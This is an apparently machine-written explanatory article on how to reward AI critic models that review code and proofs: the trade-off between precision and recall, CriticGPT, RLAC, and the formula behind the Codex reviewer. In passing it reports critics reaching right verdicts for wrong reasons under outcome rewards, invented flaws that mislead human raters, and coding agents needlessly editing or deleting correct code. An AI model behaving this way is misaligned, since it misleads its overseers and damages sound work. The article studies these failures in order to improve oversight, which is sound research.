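# Reward Design for AI Critic Models, and Whether to Reward Them for Abstaining

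## Critics, generators and the ways a critic can express doubt

A critic model is a language model that checks the work of another model, the generator. Developers use critics to check mathematical proofs, factual claims and chat answers, but the simplest example is in software. Suppose an online shop wants its discount codes to expire at midnight. A generator edits the shop's program and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it joins the main code. A critic reads the change and any surrounding code it can open. It comments that the new check uses the server's clock, so if the server runs on Paris time, a customer in Lisbon will lose the discount an hour early. When people read such comments directly, they usually call the critic a reviewer.

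*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for coding agents, producing a plausible solution has become easy and reliably checking it has become the harder problem. Critics are improving, however. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested critics on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best critic, built on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested different models on a different set of 174 changes and found that the best critics caught only about a third of the known defects.

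### What a critic produces, and for whom

A critic may return a verdict, which is an overall judgement such as "correct" or "incorrect". It may return a score, which is a verdict in numerical form, such as 0.3 out of 1 for the discount change. Or it may write findings, each describing one specific flaw, such as the time-zone bug. A finding that describes a nonexistent flaw is a false alarm.

Different kinds of model produce these forms. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) separates discriminative critics, which attach a classifier to a language model and return only a number, from generative critics, which write out an assessment. Both kinds can judge either the final result alone or each step of the work. A number takes little compute to produce, but it includes no reasoning for a reader to check.

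Critics are also used in two different ways. In training, a critic scores a generator's attempts, and the generator learns from the scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a critic's score as the reward for training a model to write mathematical proofs. In code review, a critic helps a person decide whether to approve a code change. A false alarm does little harm in training but takes up a reviewer's time and tries their patience, so Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, treat the training-time critic and OpenAI's Codex reviewer as separate design problems.

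### How a reward trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. For a coding model, the procedure can be a set of tests, with a reward of 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. When no program can do the scoring, developers use a reward model, a second model that estimates how good an output is. Training pushes the model towards whatever gets a high reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

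GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a common version of this method. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares their rewards. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a form of GRPO to a critic in which the credit for each output is its reward minus the group's average. If four reviews of the discount change earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5. The two good reviews get a credit of 0.5 and the two bad ones get −0.5, so training makes the good reviews more likely and the bad ones less likely. If all four earn the same reward, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

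Many training runs add a penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of its starting version, to stop the model from drifting into strange behaviour that happens to score well. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) calls this penalty the KL anchor, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

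### Precision and recall

Take 100 changes, of which 20 are flawed. A critic flags 25 of them, with one finding each, and is right about 15.

| | Flagged | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound changes | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the critic's findings that are real flaws, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic finds, here 15 of 20, or 75%. It is easy to raise either one if the other is allowed to fall. A critic that flagged all 100 changes would have 100% recall but only 20% precision. If it flagged only one obvious bug, it would have 100% precision but only 5% recall.

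Commercial products show the same split. Pereira and colleagues tested Gemini Code Assist, Google's code reviewer, and rated 78.0% of its comments as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects. Their measure of usefulness is looser than precision because it also counts sound advice on style or speed. Someone who judged the product by reading its comments would think well of it and could not tell what it had missed.

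### Why a generator's reward does not fit a critic

The most literal way to reuse a generator's reward would be to reward the critic whenever the generator does well after reading its feedback. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains critics this way, but notes that on short tasks without tools, the best critic may be one that solves the task itself and tells the generator to copy the solution. A more common approach scores the critic's verdict the way a generator's answer is scored, giving 1 if it matches the known verdict and 0 otherwise.

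Outcome rewards are a problem for critics because a verdict has so few possible values. A critic that must say which of two answers is better will be right half the time by guessing at random, whereas a correct program is rarely written by accident. Li and colleagues' central complaint about these rewards is that training reinforces the lucky guess along with whatever bad reasoning came before it.

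*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often critics that compare two answers reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Gemini 3 Pro checked the reasons given for each right verdict against a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the reasons failed this check in 59.0% of cases for RRM-32B, a specialised critic, 11.7% for GPT-5 with extended thinking, and 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The last figure is probably too low, since Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations. Rewarding a 14-billion-parameter critic only for its verdicts raised its accuracy slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share barely changed in an 8-billion-parameter critic, so such training does not always make the reasons worse. Wrong reasons can matter a good deal when a critic is used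 to train a generator. Before being trained this way, the 14-billion-parameter critic was about as accurate as RRM-32B, but a generator trained on its scores kept improving, while one trained on RRM-32B's scores got worse.

The same gap appears when a critic writes findings but is rewarded for its score. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their proof critic for how close its score was to an expert's. A critic that correctly gave a bad proof 0 therefore received full reward even if it had invented every flaw it listed. They then added meta-verification, in which another model checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score, and its rating multiplies the critic's reward. The average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier itself supplied those ratings, and training a critic against a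 judge can be expected to raise that judge's ratings.

Rewarding a critic directly for its findings would require a complete list of the flaws in each piece of work, and nobody has one. Failed tests show that a program is wrong but don't identify everything wrong with it. According to Yang and colleagues, human review comments are no better as an answer key because they include nitpicks and omit valid points, so a critic can lose marks for reporting a real bug that the reviewers missed. Pereira and colleagues label one defect per change and accept that others may be present. Li and colleagues have a trained model list the points that a good critique should cover, then count the points that the critic gets right (m), omits (u) or misstates (e). The critic's reward is 2m / (2m + u + 2e), which combines a precision of m / (m + e) with a recall of m / (m + u + e). But an invented flaw unrelated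 to any listed point doesn't change these counts, so this "precision" misses some false alarms.

Another difficulty is that most of the work a critic sees may be sound. In the example of 100 changes, a critic that never flagged anything would give the right verdict 80 times, and the critic in the table does only a little better, with 85. A critic's precision also depends on how common flaws are. If only 20 changes in 1,000 are flawed, and the critic still catches three quarters of the flawed changes and flags one sound change in eight, it will raise about 137 flags, of which 15 are right. Its precision then falls from 60% to 11%.

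Models seem inclined to find fault with sound work when asked to look for it. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave coding agents five correct changes and asked them to review and fix each one, with 25 runs per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made needless edits in 64% of its runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited the code in 80% of its runs and deleted the feature in the rest. Five changes are a small sample, and each agent was both critic and generator. When an external checker reported that there was nothing to fix, every agent left the code alone.

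A critic's aims can even oppose the generator's. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that the generator's output probably violates, the generator tries to produce output that violates none, and an outside validator decides whether the output meets the named requirement. The validator is essential because without it the critic could win by claiming violations that don't exist.

### Learning to check without learning to produce

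It is tempting to suppose that a model cannot learn to judge solutions that it could not write itself, in which case a critic's training would depend on the generator's. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, showed that this is not so, and they showed it for the type of critic where the supposition looks most natural. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to a language model. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score for an answer is

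r = β ln(π / π_ref),

where π is the probability that the trained model would write that answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting version, and β is a fixed positive number. To raise an answer's score is therefore to make the model more likely to write it.

However, the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and both can be tiny. Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even though its total probability of writing a correct answer has grown by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, that factor is about 7.4. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct solution could then score every correct solution above every wrong one and still have less than a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of writing a correct one.

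The researchers then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them.

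This result is about critics that rank answers on an artificial task, and it leaves open whether a model can explain a flaw in work it could not have done. Accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee understanding. In another experiment by the same researchers, reward models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Implicit reward models ranked the original replies perfectly, but their accuracy fell to about 2% when the researchers paraphrased the replies. Explicit reward models stayed at 100%.

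To produce a good critic, training has to reward checking, because a model that is good at producing answers is not necessarily good at checking them. Shao and colleagues observed that models rewarded in training for correct final answers often declare faulty proofs valid, even when the errors are obvious.

### Silence, abstention, low confidence and escalation

In the discount-code example, the critic might be unable to open the file that sets the server's time zone. It would then have some evidence of a bug but could not confirm it. It could respond in several ways, which are easy to confuse because each avoids a false alarm.

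A critic can stay silent by making no finding. The reader then cannot tell whether it checked the time zone and found no problem or never considered it. In the table above, 5 of the 75 changes without a finding are flawed, or about 7%, compared with 20% of all changes. Silence is therefore useful evidence, but readers may mistake it for proof that a change has no flaws. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) includes a complaint from practitioners that automated review creates false confidence.

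A critic abstains by stating explicitly that it cannot tell. The critic in *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026), which compares conflicting claims from different attempts at a problem, does this with the verdict UNKNOWN, and must say whether the evidence is insufficient or the claims do not concern the same fact. An UNKNOWN verdict never justifies a correction. Once a critic can abstain, its accuracy means little without its coverage, the share of cases on which it does not abstain. A critic that abstains on 30 cases in 100 has a coverage of 70%, and it may make few errors on those 70 only because it left out the hard ones. It is doubtful that models abstain at the right times. Earlier work reviewed in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that large models tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they lack the necessary information, and that small models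 sometimes abstain when they have it. Those results come from models that answer questions, not from critics.

The critic might instead report the bug with a low confidence, such as 40%. The reader then sees the suspected bug and can decide what to do about it, but the number helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 40 of every 100 findings labeled 40% turn out to be real.

The critic can also escalate, passing the undecided case to a stronger model, a test or a person. Here a test with the server's clock set to another time zone would settle the matter. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that keeps the verdict of a judge model, JEV, when JEV's confidence is high and sends the other cases to GPT-6. With 23% of cases escalated, the pair cost a third as much as GPT-6 alone and was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 90.0%. This arrangement depends on a first judge that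 is usually right and whose confidence is a good guide to when it is right. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the first judge agreed with the stronger one on only 34% to 66% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and the rule escalated between 92% and 100% of cases.

Escalation also affects the value of an abstention. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* explains that once a declined case goes to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what counts, and that setting a fixed penalty for declining amounts to assuming the next decision maker's losses are always the same.

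Any reward scheme for a critic that can abstain must assign a reward to abstaining, even if that reward is zero. If abstaining earns nothing and a wrong verdict carries no penalty, guessing always does at least as well as abstaining. If abstaining earns as much as a right verdict, the critic has no reason to risk giving a verdict. Between these extremes, the rewards set an abstention threshold, the probability of being right below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering. Silence also has a reward value, and a critic rewarded for reporting no problems in sound work gets the same reward whether or not it checked. The designer therefore has to decide which of silence, abstention, low stated confidence and escalation, if any, to reward.

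## Rewarding the critic for finding every flaw

Some developers want a critic to find every flaw in a piece of work, even if it also reports some that don't exist. They argue that someone can check a false alarm and discard it, whereas nobody has a reason to look again for a missed flaw, so it may go unnoticed until it causes trouble. This assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is often true. For example, a reviewer has to think about how an online shop runs to notice that a discount code expires by the server's clock, but someone who has been told of the problem only needs to look up the server's time zone.

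Suppose, in the earlier example of 100 changes, that a more aggressive critic flags 19 of the 20 flawed changes and 40 of the 80 sound ones, for a precision of only 32%. A second check then filters out 80% of the false alarms and, by mistake, 5% of the real flaws. About 18 real flaws and 8 false alarms remain, which gives a recall of 90% and a precision of 69%, compared with 75% and 60% for the original critic. Applying the same check to the original critic's findings would raise its precision to 88% but lower its recall to 71%, because a filter can only remove findings. The aggressive critic's advantage depends on a good filter, which has to check 59 findings instead of 25.

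### Critiques as help for human evaluators

The approach goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. They worried that if people judge a model's output carelessly during training, the model may learn to produce work that looks good but has flaws people tend to miss. A critic could point out those flaws.

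Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a short story. Paid labellers wrote critiques of summaries, and the model learned to imitate them through supervised learning, with no reward for recall or precision. But the researchers favoured recall when they used the critic, making it write a critique even when the summary was perfect. They could then sort the good critiques from the bad with a separate helpfulness score, the model's estimate of the probability that a critique was valid and helpful.

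In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws; most of the extra flaws were minor, but they also found more major and critical ones.

The researchers tested whether a long list of criticisms would talk people into accepting bad ones. They had some labellers write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and then judge other labellers' critiques of them. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers judged 73% of the unassisted critiques and 71% of the assisted ones valid, while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The assisted critiques included only the model's suggestions that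 labellers chose to keep, so the critic's own precision may have been much lower. The results support the argument for recall because they suggest that people could filter out the bad criticisms.

More suggestions also helped labellers find flaws. In an earlier test, they found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without suggestions, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. They took about 6.3 minutes both without suggestions and with eight. However, summaries are easy to check. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) puts the time to evaluate one at about ten minutes. A false alarm about a large program could take longer than that to rule out.

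The same study found signs that critics leave out flaws they could report. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model predicted directly whether each summary had a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged how serious the critiques were. Direct prediction worked better, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI took this to mean that models detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words. If so, rewarding recall might lead models to report those problems. But Saunders and colleagues also suggested that direct prediction may have worked better because the model recognised a labeller's writing style and guessed that this labeller's summaries tended to be poor. On some artificial tasks, including addition, critiques worked better than direct prediction.

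### Training CriticGPT on planted bugs

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT. The training used standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a reward model trained on people's ratings. The main novelty was the code that the critic had to check.

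Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a ChatGPT answer, then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, a function was supposed to return a list of separate empty lists. The contractor changed it so that every entry referred to the same list, so editing one entry would change them all. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

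Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, the contractor rated from 1 to 7 whether it

- mentioned the planted bug,
- was comprehensive, meaning that it missed no clear and severe problem,
- contained at least one nitpick, and
- contained at least one invented problem.

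The contractor also rated the critiques' overall quality relative to one another, and a reward model was trained to predict these rankings. The critic was then trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

CriticGPT was rewarded for more than recall. Contractors were instructed to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks, so an invented bug should have lowered a critique's rank. The planted bug gave recall more weight in the reward because it was one definite flaw that a critique either caught or missed.

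Planting bugs also made the ratings more consistent. Without a known bug, a contractor may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true or whether a critique has missed something important, and may judge its style instead. Many unaltered answers also have no serious flaw. When McAleese and colleagues had several contractors rate the same critiques, the contractors agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They also agreed more often about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug.

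Agreement among raters matters because a reward model trained on contradictory ratings learns people's preferences less accurately. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, although the comparison relied on GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers suspected that contradictory ratings were the reason. However, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than ChatGPT's natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

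### Using search to find more flaws

Reinforcement learning alone made the critic cautious. On natural bugs, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's, although ChatGPT had also received more training. McAleese and colleagues recovered some of the lost recall by adding a search at inference time.

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a highlight, a passage that it quotes from the code. The search forces it to start a highlight and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two critiques with the highest reward-model scores, forces each to start another highlight, and again samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 28 candidates, from which the search picks the one with the highest value of

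reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights.

Suppose the search has produced three critiques of the discount-code change. Critique A reports only the time-zone bug. B adds two smaller problems, and C adds three doubtful ones to B's list. With invented scores, the totals are:

| Critique | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total, modifier 0.1 | Total, modifier 0.25 | Total, modifier 0.5 |
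|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | **2.10** | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| B | 3 | 1.6 | 1.90 | **2.35** | 3.10 |
| C | 6 | 0.7 | 1.30 | 2.20 | **3.70** |

The modifier is the largest drop in score allowed for each extra highlight. The search picks A when the modifier is 0.1, B when it is 0.25 and C when it is 0.5. Moving from A to B adds two highlights and lowers the score by 0.4 points, or 0.2 per highlight, so B overtakes A once the modifier exceeds 0.2. Moving from B to C lowers the score by 0.3 per highlight. The modifier rewards an invented problem as much as a real one, so only the reward model's score penalizes false alarms.

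This design lets a developer change the balance between precision and recall without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which averaged two to five highlights per critique, and used the one that averaged four for most of their tests. Higher settings made critiques more comprehensive but also added nitpicks and reports of nonexistent bugs.

Another way to raise recall after training is to run a critic several times and act on any flaw it reports. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) accepts a mathematical proof only if every run accepts it. If each run has an independent 50% chance of catching the error in a faulty proof, five runs will catch it 97% of the time. But if each run also has a 10% chance of rejecting a sound proof, five runs will reject 41% of sound proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025)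 applies the same rule to smaller and smaller parts of a proof. Its critic checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it detects an error. Stopping early saves computation on faulty proofs, but a sound proof must still pass every check.

### How well CriticGPT worked

The researchers tested CriticGPT on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and that an earlier rater had caught. Contractors who didn't know each critique's source preferred CriticGPT's to one written by a person in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 63% as well. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent around 50 minutes on each critique. Because a person had already found every bug in this test, the results don't show how well CriticGPT catches the bugs ChatGPT makes by itself that people miss.

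CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. Throughout the project, critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. This happens because a critic that reports weaker suspicions will be right about some and wrong about others, not because inventing bugs helps. Training can still improve precision and recall together. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training.

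Another test used answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. Most were not about code. CriticGPT, again without search, wrote a critique of each answer. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate sample, second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first rater had called flawless.

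The gap between 24% and 6% overstates the benefit of showing people critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged half of the answers and the other half had been sound, the rate across all answers would have been 12%. The result still shows that the critic found serious problems that a person had missed, which is the kind of case the argument for recall is about. But about three quarters of its flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some of those flags would have pointed to minor flaws, and others would have been false alarms.

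The best evidence that people can filter out false alarms comes from teams in which a contractor edited CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often deleted comments and more rarely added their own. In 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the team's critique to one written by an unassisted person. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone and about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer false alarms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, though more than those of people working alone. CriticGPT alone did not match the teams' balance of comprehensiveness against false alarms and nitpicks at any setting of the length modifier.

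Filtering doesn't help if the critic can't find the flaw. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution passed the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without search, made no significant difference because the critic could not spot the bugs.

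### Checking every accusation automatically

False alarms do much less harm when a program can filter them out. In *RLAC*, where critic and generator compete, an external validator does this filtering. The critic must name exactly one requirement that the output probably violates. The critic earns 1 if the validator confirms the violation and 0 otherwise, and the generator earns the reverse. Unlike schemes that reward a critic for the improvements that follow from its feedback, *RLAC* never requires the generator to revise its work.

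A perfect critic could catch every faulty output with a single accusation per output, without listing every fault. Suppose R(c) is 1 if the output meets requirement c and 0 if it does not. The output is correct only if R(c) is 1 for every requirement, which means the smallest R(c) is 1. A perfect critic would always name a requirement with the smallest value, so checking that one would settle whether the output was correct.

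The researchers trained generators to write short biographies and Python programs. For biographies, the critic names a false claim and the sentence that contains it. The validator checks that the claim appears in that sentence, then looks for evidence in Wikipedia. For programs, the critic supplies an input meant to break the code. The validator runs the code and a reference solution on that input and compares the results, so the critic does not determine the correct output.

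RLAC raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but made 5.7 times as many calls to the validator. The gains on programs were smaller. For one version of Qwen2.5-Coder, RLAC raised the average score on a set of coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, while training on a full set of tests raised it to 52.3. RLAC executed about 192,000 test cases, and training on the full set executed 7.86 million.

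These scores measure the generators, but the study also tracked the critic during training. By the sixteenth round on biographies, about 60% of the claims it called false were true. A human reader would soon lose patience with such a critic, but here the validator rejected the mistaken criticisms, and the generator still learned from the remaining 40%. When the researchers replaced the validator's judgements with random ones in a test on a smaller model, the share of the generator's facts that were correct fell slightly over training, from 61.9% to 60.7%.

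The critic also had to keep learning. In the same test, a generator trained against a frozen critic wrote biographies with an average of 17.8 correct facts, down from 19.6 before training, while a generator whose critic kept training averaged 21.6. The first generator had a slightly higher percentage of correct facts, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but it achieved this by writing less. On programs, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the other critic's share stayed above 39%.

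RLAC's reward would not by itself produce a thorough reviewer, because a critic that has named one real failure gains nothing from naming a second. The critic also has to claim that every output has a flaw, even a perfect one, because it gets no reward for abstaining.

### When false alarms get through

The main objection to rewarding recall is that false alarms often fool raters. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing bugs the critic had invented. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of bad work. In training, a false alarm wastes no programmer's time, but if it fools a rater, it leads to a wrong label, and the generator may then learn to avoid something correct.

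Using a model as the filter does not necessarily solve the problem. Saunders and colleagues generated several critiques of each summary, took the highest helpfulness score among them, and used it to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones. Generating more critiques improved the results, but they appeared to level off below those the model got by directly predicting whether a summary was flawed. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favoured nitpicks over serious flaws. A better filter might make extra false alarms harmless, but this one did not.

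McAleese and colleagues also acknowledged that their CriticGPT experiments did not establish which balance between invented bugs and missed ones would most help the people rating ChatGPT's answers. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting of the critic and train on each set, which they considered too expensive. They also assumed, without testing, that catching more bugs would lead to a better generator, and they noted that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the ratings.

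Whether to reward the critic for finding every flaw also depends on who reads its findings. CriticGPT's readers were contractors paid to examine each comment, whereas a programmer can stop reading a reviewer that is often wrong. OpenAI later favoured precision for its deployed code reviewer.

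## Rewarding the critic only for findings worth reading

A code reviewer helps only if programmers keep reading its comments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass many technically sound defences because they are impractical, and that they will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer too. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code reviewers, measures a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares useful comments with wrong, irrelevant or trivial ones. It warns that a low ratio can tire developers until they abandon the tool. Both claims are plausible, but neither source has data on how many people gave up on a noisy reviewer.

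When Cloudflare simply gave a language model a code change and asked for bugs, the model produced a flood of vague suggestions, invented syntax errors, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it (*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, 2026). *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared a reviewer of that name with general coding agents on 200 changes. In one configuration, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments, about 23 per change. It found 28.9% of the known issues, but only 7.23% of its comments were correct, so a developer would have read about 14 comments for each correct one. OpenAI's Codex was correct in 27.82% of its comments, but its overall score implies that it found only about 5% of the issues. The makers of a competing tool produced these figures, and a comment reporting a real flaw missing from their answer key would presumably count as incorrect.

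### When a finding is worth reporting

Trębacz and colleagues want a reviewer to report a finding only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. They write the value of a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

The first cost, C_saved, is the harm that people avoid by learning of a real flaw. The reader pays the verification cost whether or not the finding is right. The false-alarm cost is the further damage that a wrong finding does. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, and S, V and F are the three costs in the order above, the finding is worth reporting when

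pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, or p > (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose the critic loses 1 point for each finding it reports, because someone has to check it, and another 3 points if the finding is a false alarm. A flaw worth 10 points is then worth reporting when the critic's confidence is above 4/13, or about 31%. For a flaw worth 2 points, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. A flaw worth 1 point or less is never worth reporting, even when the critic is certain, because the deduction for checking it is at least as large as its value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

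In the discount-code example, a critic that is 40% sure of a time-zone bug worth 10 should report it, since the expected value is 4 − 1 − 1.8 = 1.2. If the shop had hardly any customers abroad and the bug was worth only 2, the expected value would be −2, and the critic should not report it. If the critic quotes the line that sets the server's clock and so halves the effort of checking, the break-even confidence falls from 80% to 70% for the bug worth 2 and from 31% to 27% for the bug worth 10.

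False alarms can do more harm than wasting a reader's time. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment on 15 coding tasks whose solutions already passed every test. Imbue's reviewer, Vet, found issues in eight of the solutions. Six were requests for more tests, and two were real issues or possible edge cases. When coding agents acted on the findings, most of the solutions kept working, but one broke because the agent changed more than the finding called for. Even a true finding can therefore lead to damage, and the formula has no separate term for a botched repair.

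OpenAI presents the formula as a goal and does not say what reward it used to train the reviewer. But the formula would be easy to turn into a reward. With the numbers above, a correct report of a flaw worth 10 would earn 9, a false alarm would earn −4 and silence would earn 0. A critic that maximised its expected reward would report such a flaw whenever its confidence was above 31%. The hard part would be working out afterwards whether each finding was right and how much harm the flaw would have done.

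When the chance that a flaw is real falls below the break-even point, the critic reports nothing and gives no reason. Suppose it has four independent suspicions about a change, each with a 25% chance of being a real flaw worth 10. None reaches the break-even point of 31%, so the critic reports nothing, although there is a 68% chance that at least one is real. The formula compares reporting a flaw with saying nothing, and assigns no value to an abstention.

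### The evidence from the Codex reviewer

OpenAI trained its Codex reviewer for a high signal-to-noise ratio and accepted modestly lower recall. Experienced software engineers then assessed its comments on recent changes to popular open-source programs. GPT-5, with a default prompt and access only to the changed lines, found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. The trained reviewer's comments were less likely than GPT-5's to be wrong or unimportant.

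Training accounted for only part of the improvement. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code, and that specialised training improved the results further. Developers can also choose how selective the reviewer is without retraining it, by telling it to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. CriticGPT's length modifier gave its users a similar choice.

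The engineers' judgements are uncertain. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz said that even experienced engineers find it very hard to tell whether a comment is correct when they don't maintain the code. Several times she had thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that the reviewer was right. Hurried evaluators may mark some true findings as false alarms, and a reward based on their ratings would teach the critic to leave out the bugs that are hardest to confirm.

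In use, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had generated entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues took the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer stays effective on its own model's code. The seven-point gap could have several causes, including more false alarms on Codex's code and authors who care less about code they did not write.

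In another test, they collected issues that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many the newer reviewer could find with different amounts of reasoning. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues, and extra computation mainly reduced false alarms. Less reassuringly, it consistently found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster with less reasoning.

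The acceptance rate, the share of comments that authors accept, doesn't measure missed flaws. If the reviewer comments on 36 of 100 changes, the rate leaves out the other 64. A critic rewarded for its acceptance rate could raise it by making only the most obvious comments, and would then miss more bugs. The two measures can differ widely, as with Gemini Code Assist, which made many useful comments but detected few defects. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether a comment is right, since an author may make a harmless but unnecessary change, especially when Codex does the editing. OpenAI reported that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, which is more relevant to missed flaws, but it gave no figures.

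### Why a training-time checker can be more sensitive

OpenAI recommends the opposite balance for a critic that scores code during training. The aim there is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider an over-sensitive critic acceptable.

This follows from the formula. V is close to zero because no person checks the finding, and F is small because a single false alarm has little effect on a generator that learns from thousands of scores. If V is 0.1 and F is 0.5, the critic should report a flaw worth 10 when its confidence is above about 6%. The training-time critic can also have extra information about the task, so it knows what the code is supposed to do. A deployed reviewer often has to guess, because real projects have incomplete specifications and changing conventions, so it may report something the developer did on purpose as a bug.

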